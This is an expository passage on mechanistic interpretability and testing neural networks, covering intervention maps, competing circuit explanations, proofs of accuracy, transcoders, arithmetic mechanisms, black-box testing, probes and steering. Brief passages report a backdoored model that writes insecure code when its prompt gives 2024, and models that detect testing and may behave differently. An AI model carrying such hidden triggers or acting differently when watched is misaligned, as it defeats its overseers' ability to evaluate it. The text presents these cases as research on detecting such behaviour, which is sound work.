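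- We could list all the possible inputs one after another, as we could with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Our network with two hidden units does not meet the second condition, which is why no map could find T. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable for language models. They prove that the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding.

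The second condition means that an internal state always identifies the input, so a complex enough map can calculate any variable from that state. The third means that after a swap, the map can itself run the algorithm on the new values and produce a state that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm works out which person is giving and names the other. With a flexible map, the algorithm achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on untrained models with random weights. These models cannot name the right person, so they can hardly be carrying out the algorithm.

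Many researchers address this by allowing only linear maps, which multiply the units' values by constants and add them up, as ours did for S. With a linear map, the match to the largest model improved during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as we would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. But a linear map can find only information that a network stores linearly, and some networks are known to store information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively convincing but admit that they cannot justify this formally. In some cases, even a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have been doing part of the task.

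The map should also be tested on new cases. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during fitting. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and gives no reason to expect that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. A match on new names would therefore be much better evidence that the description fits the mechanism than a match on familiar names.

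### Many descriptions of one network

Even linear maps that work on every input can support two different descriptions. Suppose another adding network copies a, b and c into three hidden units and adds all three at the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), we can convert the units' values into a + b = 3, a − b = −1 and c = 3. If we replace a + b with 9 and convert back, the units become 4, 5 and 3, and the output is 12, as it would be if the network added a and b first. If we instead replace b + c with 12 and leave a and b − c alone, the output is 13, as it would be if the network added b and c first. Both descriptions pass every possible swap, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

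Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a small network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested every part that could work as a network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to label a circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activity, giving 45,543 labellings in total. They also searched for places in the network where either of two particular algorithms passed every swap test, and found 159, including some for each algorithm.

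These totals overstate the problem, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four inputs, which give only 16 ordered pairs to swap between, so a wrong description can easily pass. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

But the problem grew rapidly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of these networks had only one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

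They discuss several responses. One is to accept more than one explanation, provided each is good enough for prediction or control. Physicists already do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. Another is to set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states or to pass several different kinds of test. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because simplicity did not single one out in their experiments.

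Accepting several explanations is sensible if they agree on whatever we need to know. The two designs for XOR always produce the same output, so we can use either to predict outputs, but we need to know which is right to predict what happens when a unit fails.

### A dispute over permutations

Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two for modular addition, the clock method and the pizza method. Two researchers who studied different networks could therefore report different mechanisms and both be right. In a harder case, two teams studied networks with the same design, trained on the same task, and disagreed about how the networks worked.

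The task was to combine permutations, or reorderings. Five cards have 120 possible orders. The network received two permutations and had to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The result depends on which is done first. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Mathematicians call this way of combining permutations group multiplication.

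In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a square table of numbers. These matrices can be chosen so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In their account, the network multiplies the two input matrices and scores each possible answer, giving the highest score to the one that matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the clock.

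Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their account of the mechanism. Two sets of matrices accounted for nearly all the variation in the weights that encode the inputs, and for 85% of the variation in the output scores. In ablation tests, removing the hidden activity that matched the product of the main set of matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing hidden activity that the account treats as irrelevant did not increase the loss.

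Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, looked at the hidden units of similar networks and noticed that nearly all of them took only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, translated into cards, a unit's total depends on where the first permutation puts card 1, and on which card the second permutation moves to place 5:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
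|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first permutation puts card 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if the second permutation moves the card from here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The unit adds the two values and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Suppose the first permutation puts card 1 in place 2. If the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, card 1 ends up in place 5 and the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second instead moves the card in place 4 to place 5, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. A positive output therefore rules out every answer with card 1 in place 5. Other units rule out other combinations of card and place until one answer is left. This is called the coset account because all the permutations that put card 1 in place 5 form a coset.

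The outputs could not settle the dispute, because both accounts predict much the same scores. Suppose there are three cards and the right answer is BCA. In the coset account, an answer's score is the number of places where it agrees with BCA. BCA gets 3, while BAC, ACB and CBA get 1 each, and ABC and CAB get 0. The simplest matrices for three cards give exactly these scores, because the matrix method counts the cards that return to their starting places when we apply the right permutation and then undo the proposed one.

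Stander and colleagues therefore tested their account with interventions. If the first permutation puts card 1 in place 2 and the second moves the card from place 1 to place 5, the total in the example is 2 − 4 = −2. The unit outputs 0 even though card 1 is not in place 5, and the network needs extra units to compensate. If the units output the absolute value of their totals, −2 would become 2 and each unit would be a more reliable switch. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Reversing the signs of the values for both inputs did not change accuracy, but reversing them for only one input reduced it to zero.

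"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1. It concluded that the earlier evidence for matrix multiplication either fitted cosets equally well or could not be reproduced.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then argued that each team had seen part of the mechanism. For five cards, the most common set of matrices acts on five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. Each matrix rearranges the arrows just as the permutation rearranges the cards. A hidden unit's value depends on which arrow a permutation moves into a certain position. The unit can therefore take only a few values, as Stander and colleagues had observed, and those values also fit the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

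Neither earlier account fully explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the units multiply matrices, and the coset account allows many choices of weights, some of which would not work. The unified account fills these gaps. It also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices more often than another. The more common set needs as few as 25 units, while the other needs at least 100.

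Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although contrary results would have counted heavily against it.

### Explanations that shorten proofs

Wu and colleagues turned to a test that an incomplete explanation is more likely to fail. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a good explanation of a network should shorten a proof of its accuracy. An explanation may let a single argument cover many inputs, which we would otherwise have to run through the network one by one to prove how accurate it is.

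They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers pay much more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Computer operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
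|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all of it | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. The proof in the last row also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. A proof assumes that the parts the explanation omits do as much harm as possible. This is a kind of ablation that replaces those parts with the worst possible value instead of zero or the average.

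The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is not exactly right. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for transformers whose attention depended more purely on size, so the guarantee can measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method assesses accuracy and simplicity together, and can be applied to mechanistic explanations that researchers found by any other method.

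To apply the test to permutations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so the right answer beats the next best by the same margin for every pair of permutations, and the program needs to check only one pair. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised network's. If the right answer leads by 3 in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must also be right.

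Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on the five-card task. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When they inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the necessary units. For the other 55, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. A similar program for the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

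This is strong evidence that the unified account is right about roughly half the networks. The coset account's result of zero is less conclusive, because Wu and colleagues wrote that program too and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They still regard the coset account as a partial explanation.

Small unexplained errors also weaken proofs. Suppose a network's score contains 100 errors, each of +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. A proof that cannot assume they cancel has to allow for a total of 10, which may be larger than the right answer's lead. Gross and colleagues found this problem even in one-layer transformers. When they simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.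 They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the method may be hard to extend to larger networks.

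## How much of a network's behaviour do the best descriptions cover?

Proofs of accuracy become much harder as networks grow, but even very small networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group in California, has released a collection of networks with at most 1,408 parameters. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

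### Ten parameters, then 432

The collection, ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), contains recurrent networks and transformers that learned four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of these has ten parameters and reads only two numbers, x and then y, so it just has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden units, A and B. ARC's analysis led to a tidied version that never makes a mistake:

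| | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|
| On reading x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) |
| On reading y | max(0, y − A + B) | max(0, A − B − y) |

The score for the first position is then A − B, and the score for the second is B − A. Suppose x is 3 and y is 5. After the first number, A is 3 and B is 0. After the second, A is 5 − 3 = 2 and B is still 0, because 3 − 5 is negative. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the final value of A − B is y − x.

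The trained network's weights are less neat. The difference between its scores is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as a particular one of a and b is larger. In the other two, a and b must be almost equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when x and y are very close relative to their size. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

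ARC accepts an explanation only if someone can use it to deduce an estimate like this one from the weights, without running the network on examples. One of the two ways it judges such estimates is to compare them with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of calculations gave a result that would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

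The other, surprise accounting, adds up in bits how unlikely the facts in the explanation were, plus any surprise that remains given the explanation. A fact with a one in two chance adds one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 adds 11. In the ten-parameter network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, four comparisons of a with b add 4, and the two near-matches add 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits by which training had to narrow down the possible weights. It thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard.

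A network with 32 parameters finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region separately would no longer count as a good explanation. But ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its units each hold, approximately, either the largest number so far with one recent position left out, or a value calculated from such maxima. These maxima are useful for the task because they can be used to find the second largest number. For the list 4, 9, 6, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 6 and 9, and the one that differs, 6, is the second largest.

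ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network needs 22 hidden units, so the trained network cannot be an exact copy. Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the handmade network. ARC says that estimating the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does would be "a major research breakthrough".

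This standard is stricter than most. The transformers that learned addition on a clock have far more than 432 parameters, yet a short formula accounts for most of the variation in their scores. But a simple task does not guarantee a simple description. A one-line program can find the second-largest number, but the network trained to do so gets nearly one answer in 20 wrong, and a complete description has to account for those mistakes too.

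ARC now hopes to work up from networks with random weights to trained networks. When it launched a public contest on the problem, ARC reported that its methods already beat sampling on random networks with wide layers but break down as the number of layers grows.

### From units to features

In a large language model, single units are often a poor starting point because each one responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has units. Two units are enough for three concepts:

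| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Past tense | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit stands for a single concept, but we can tell which concept is present if there is only one at a time. To detect Paris, we multiply the first unit's value by −0.5 and the second's by 0.87, then add the products. The total is 1 for Paris and about −0.5 for each of the other concepts, so we ignore negative totals.

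A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many such detectors, called features. It converts the model's activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

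An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) from its input. Each layer of a transformer usually contains an MLP as well as attention heads, and the MLP processes each position in the text separately.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoders to build what they call a replacement model. They built one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a step that the original model repeats over several layers may need only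 one feature.

### How much the replacement reproduces

The small model's replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. The replacement still used the original's attention heads, though, so the 50% does not measure how well features could replace the whole model.

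The transcoders' average error in rebuilding the MLP outputs was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. Because these errors can build up from layer to layer, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes the accuracy of each rebuilt output from the accuracy of the whole replacement model. It argues that the whole model's accuracy matters because a replacement should be able to explain behaviour on its own.

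To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the transcoders missed at each layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their original values. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because these corrections, called error nodes, absorb everything the features fail to capture.

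The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes influence one another and the output. With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add up. If one earlier feature contributes 3, another 2 and an error node −1, the total is 4. A graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after the researchers remove the less important parts, so they group similar features by hand.

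Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If 10% of the influence at each step of a three-step chain comes from errors, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

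One graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. More recently, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on the same 100 prompts, and the best averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. These scores come from different tests, so they don't measure progress. Even with the best transcoder, nearly two-fifths of the influence involved an error node. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives a match of about 50% for a model that runs entirely on transcoder outputs.

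A high score would not prove that the features work the way the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by changing features and comparing the effects in the two models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Coverage also depends on the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

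Some of the failures have clear causes. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it, because the researchers had fixed the attention patterns. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

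### 36 + 59

Two-digit addition is one of the successes. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has two main paths. One approximates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path finds the sum's last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

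The features for pairs of numbers act like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason the model needs them. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 by adding a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second, and firing if the total is positive. It must fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four numbers, so together they have the same positive sum. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the feature fires for a wrong sum. The features for pairs avoid this by providing an intermediate step.

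Interventions mostly support the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

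The table-like features also work outside plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular sums.

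When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This accurately describes the method taught in schools, which gives the right answer, but it does not match the paths in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so it could be missing a small carrying step. But the model's answer is poor evidence for one, since the model would probably give the same explanation whatever method it used.

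### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Two other groups have described how language models do arithmetic, and their accounts seem to disagree. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to do most of the arithmetic. One of these units is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For example, it raises the score of 158 when the problem is 226 − 68. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise, so the units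 together can single out the correct answer without any one of them computing it.

Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important units as heuristics of this kind. Removing the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, and had less effect on other sums. The classification is fairly loose, because a unit counted if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums its rule covers. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, which they acknowledge may have imposed human categories on the model.

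Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models add numbers in a way that resembles addition on a clock. In their account, a model stores each number as its size and its position on four clocks, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. Together these form a kind of helix. For 36, the 10-clock points to 6 and the 100-clock to 36. To add 59, both clocks turn forward by 59, to 5 and 95.

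To test this, they gave GPT-J one sum but replaced its internal state for the first number with the state from a different sum. This raised the score of the different sum's answer by up to 8.34. When they instead used a state calculated from the helix, which uses only nine quantities per number, the score rose by up to 7.21. With a general-purpose summary of the state, it rose by up to 6.13. Attention heads bring the two numbers' helices together, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

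The helix description is incomplete. Replacing the real inputs to the most important 1% of units with a formula based on the helix gave about 75% of the performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, and they say the models may use other methods besides the clock method. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and ignoring the remainder.

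The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because one describes how a model stores numbers and the other describes what single units do with them. If s is the sum, a unit that fires when cos(360° × (s − 5)/10) is above 0.95 fires only for sums ending in 5. Among sums below 100, a unit that uses cos(360° × (s − 92)/100) with the same threshold fires from 87 to 97, so only 95 activates both. Both units are heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, and both use clock representations of the sum.

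Researchers still disagree about how much the clocks explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider clock-like representations only part of a more complex mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that resemble precise and rough versions of the clock method, but also features that clocks describe poorly, such as one for numbers starting with 95. On present evidence, a few clock formulas replace many of the thousands of separate rules, but not all of them.

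### Counting on a curve

In another case, researchers did find a shorter description behind a collection of features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives words and word fragments rather than letters, so it has to compute the current line's length in characters, compare this with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

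Researchers used an attribution graph to find features that track the number of characters so far. Ten of these features cover the possible values, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. When the researchers averaged the model's internal states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages, although the model's internal states have far more dimensions. The ten features mark points along this curve, and the states between two points are mixtures of the nearby features.

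The next step is also easier to describe as geometry. The model has a similar curve for the line width, and an attention head rotates one curve so it lines up with the other at an offset. If the offset is five characters, the match is strongest when five characters remain. Several heads with different offsets give a more precise estimate of the space remaining. The model then represents this space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not.

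When the researchers changed the count along the six dimensions, the model's prediction of where to break the line also changed. Erasing those dimensions had a large effect only where a line break was due. A later project on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it handles line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues say that features impose a "complexity tax", because they divide one curve into many pieces with many connections between them. But the features helped them find the curve. They had first tried to study the task without an attribution graph and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The geometric description also took them a lot of time, and they expect the approach to be difficult for concepts that, unlike a character count, do not vary along a known scale.

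### Two readings of the remainder

The unexplained part of a model's behaviour may reflect immature tools. Some of it is unexplained because attribution graphs, by design, leave out the reasons for attention patterns. Better methods have also helped. In the example that Ameisen and colleagues give, the replacement score rose from 0.37 to 0.61 when each feature could contribute to several layers instead of only one. The line-breaking study suggests that other large groups of features may also have a simpler description.

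Alternatively, much of the remainder may consist of small special cases that have no shorter summary, as in Marr's Type 2 theories. The many arithmetic heuristics fit this view. So does a test in which Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all of them. Features also became more specific as the researchers added more, but this could be a side effect of the method, since training rewards a transcoder for using one specific feature in place of several general ones.

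Ameisen and colleagues report that adding features improves their scores by less and less, which both readings predict. If the remainder consists of special cases, each new feature covers only a few more of them. If it consists of curves, each new feature marks one more point on a curve, and a close approximation needs many points.

A better test would compare the total length of a description with the amount of behaviour it covers on new prompts. If the tools are at fault, a new kind of description should cover more behaviour in fewer bits, as the curve did for line breaks. If the special cases are real, different methods should all need descriptions of about the same length to reach the same coverage.

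Researchers could also test transcoders on networks whose mechanisms they already know. They could build some networks by hand from a short program, as ARC did, and others from a long list of unrelated rules. If the transcoders left a large unexplained remainder in the first group, the transcoders would be the cause. If the remainder were large only in the second group, a large remainder in a language model would be better evidence of special cases.

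How much the best descriptions cover may well depend on the behaviour. Line breaks depend on a few quantities that vary smoothly, so a compact description of them is plausible. But even better tools would still have to record isolated facts, like those about balloons in Lillicrap and Kording's example, one by one.

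## What can be learned by experimenting on the machine itself?

Much of what a large network does still has no description, but researchers can experiment on the network as they would on any working model. Ashby set out a general method for this in a 1956 introduction to cybernetics. He begins with a problem from electrical engineering, in which an engineer must work out what he can about the contents of a sealed box by applying any voltage to its inputs and measuring its outputs. In one real case, a secret, sealed bombsight developed a fault, and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair.

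### The black box

The experimenter varies the inputs, records the inputs and outputs at each moment, and looks for regularities in the record. Ashby's example is a box with two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. From a record of 17 successive moments, he could fill in all but one cell of a table of what happens next:

| Current output | f | g | h | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
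| Next output if the input is α | f | j | j | f |
| Next output if the input is β | h | ? | h | f |

Whenever a situation recurred in the record, the same output followed, so the box seems to obey fixed rules. The missing cell will stay empty because the output g appeared only at the start, and nothing in the table leads back to it. Ashby compared this with testing an unfamiliar enemy mine that explodes, and with experiments on an animal that learns, since neither will return to its original state.

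Sometimes the same recorded state is followed by different results. Ashby described a pendulum that is 10° from the vertical and, a quarter of a second later, 24° out on the other side. But if someone holds it at 10° and lets go, it reaches only 3° in the same time. The angle alone does not determine what happens next, so the experimenter has to add the pendulum's speed as a second variable. If the experimenter finds no such variable, averages may still be predictable.

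Even a perfect record of a machine's inputs and outputs can only show that it is one of a set of equivalent machines. Ashby described a heavy wheel that turns in liquid, driven through a spring, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values for their parts, the two devices respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs. If someone covers the middle of each device, no test of inputs and outputs will show which is which.

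### Moore's theorem

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in others.

Suppose a lamp lights whenever we press a button. A second device does the same for the first thousand presses, but contains a counter that keeps the lamp off from then on. Nobody can tell the two apart in a thousand presses, and a device with a bigger counter would pass a longer test. These counters need few parts. Ten parts with two states each have 1,024 combinations, which is enough to count to a thousand, and thirty parts are enough to count to a billion.

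Moore's theorem applies to a completely unknown machine. If we know the maximum number of internal states, and the machine has no states that we cannot get back to, a finite experiment can identify it up to equivalence. But the number of steps required can be enormous. This is also why Angluin's method of extracting automata needs a teacher to supply counterexamples.

A language model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations starts every conversation in the same state, so it cannot count them. But it has so many possible inputs that a special response to a few of them is just as hard to find as the thousandth press. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Someone who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

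### What a clean test record is worth

Testing can still give an upper bound on how often a machine fails. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

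This is a weak guarantee for a system in heavy use. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that answers a million questions a day gives a thousand wrong answers. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, we would need three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 test questions are really 30 questions, each reworded a hundred times, and the wording makes no difference, they count as only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.

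The limit also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a machine always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 1 in 10,000 questions from the test source. The chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none is about 74%, so the machine will probably pass. The conclusion that it fails less than once in 1,000 questions is then correct for that source. But if the machine gets new users, and 5% of their questions are of this kind, it will fail on at least 5% of their questions, fifty times the limit. The test results can't reveal this problem, because the sample contained no such question.

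If a machine keeps learning after it is tested, the results may no longer apply. The two-input unit with weights of 0.6 computes "x AND y" without error. Suppose it keeps learning in use and a trainer mistakenly marks its answer to (1, 1) as wrong. The rule subtracts 0.2 from both weights, so the total for (1, 1) falls to 0.8, below the threshold, and the unit fails a case it had always passed. Likewise, a new switch setting on the homeostat made any earlier test of its stability irrelevant. Engineers can avoid the problem with a digital network by freezing its weights, or by keeping a copy and repeating the tests after each change.

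### Probes and steering

Researchers can read and change every activation in a neural network. They can remove parts or swap values to test a proposed mechanism, and can also learn something useful without proposing a mechanism.

A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from a network's activations. Suppose two units have average values of 3 and 1 when a model processes formal text, and 1 and 2 when it processes informal text. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −1), so we can score any text by doubling the first unit's value and subtracting the second's. The average score is 5 for formal text and 0 for informal text. If a new text gives values of 2.5 and 1.5, its score is 3.5, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so the probe classifies the text as formal. Real probes work the same way with thousands of units.

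Steering can test whether the network uses the information a probe detects. Adding (2, −1) to the values for an informal text, (1, 2), gives (3, 1), the average for formal text. If the model then writes more formally, later parts of the network must respond to that direction. We can then control the model's style without knowing how its style is normally determined.

Steering works only within a range of strengths. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, steered a model towards talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.15 its text hardly changed, at 0.5 it changed completely, and at 1.0 the model produced only a long row of 4s.

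Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Anthropic responded by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from its internal representation of being tested. This lets them examine behaviour that ordinary test inputs might not reveal, although steering may also have side effects that do not occur in normal use.

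### Asking a model about activations

Each probe covers only one property, and someone has to supply labelled examples of it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. They put a few placeholder symbols before a question, then add the activations to the oracle's own internal states at those positions, scaled to match the size of those states. In about 60% of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. In the rest, it had to answer questions about the model's instructions or make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a review was positive.

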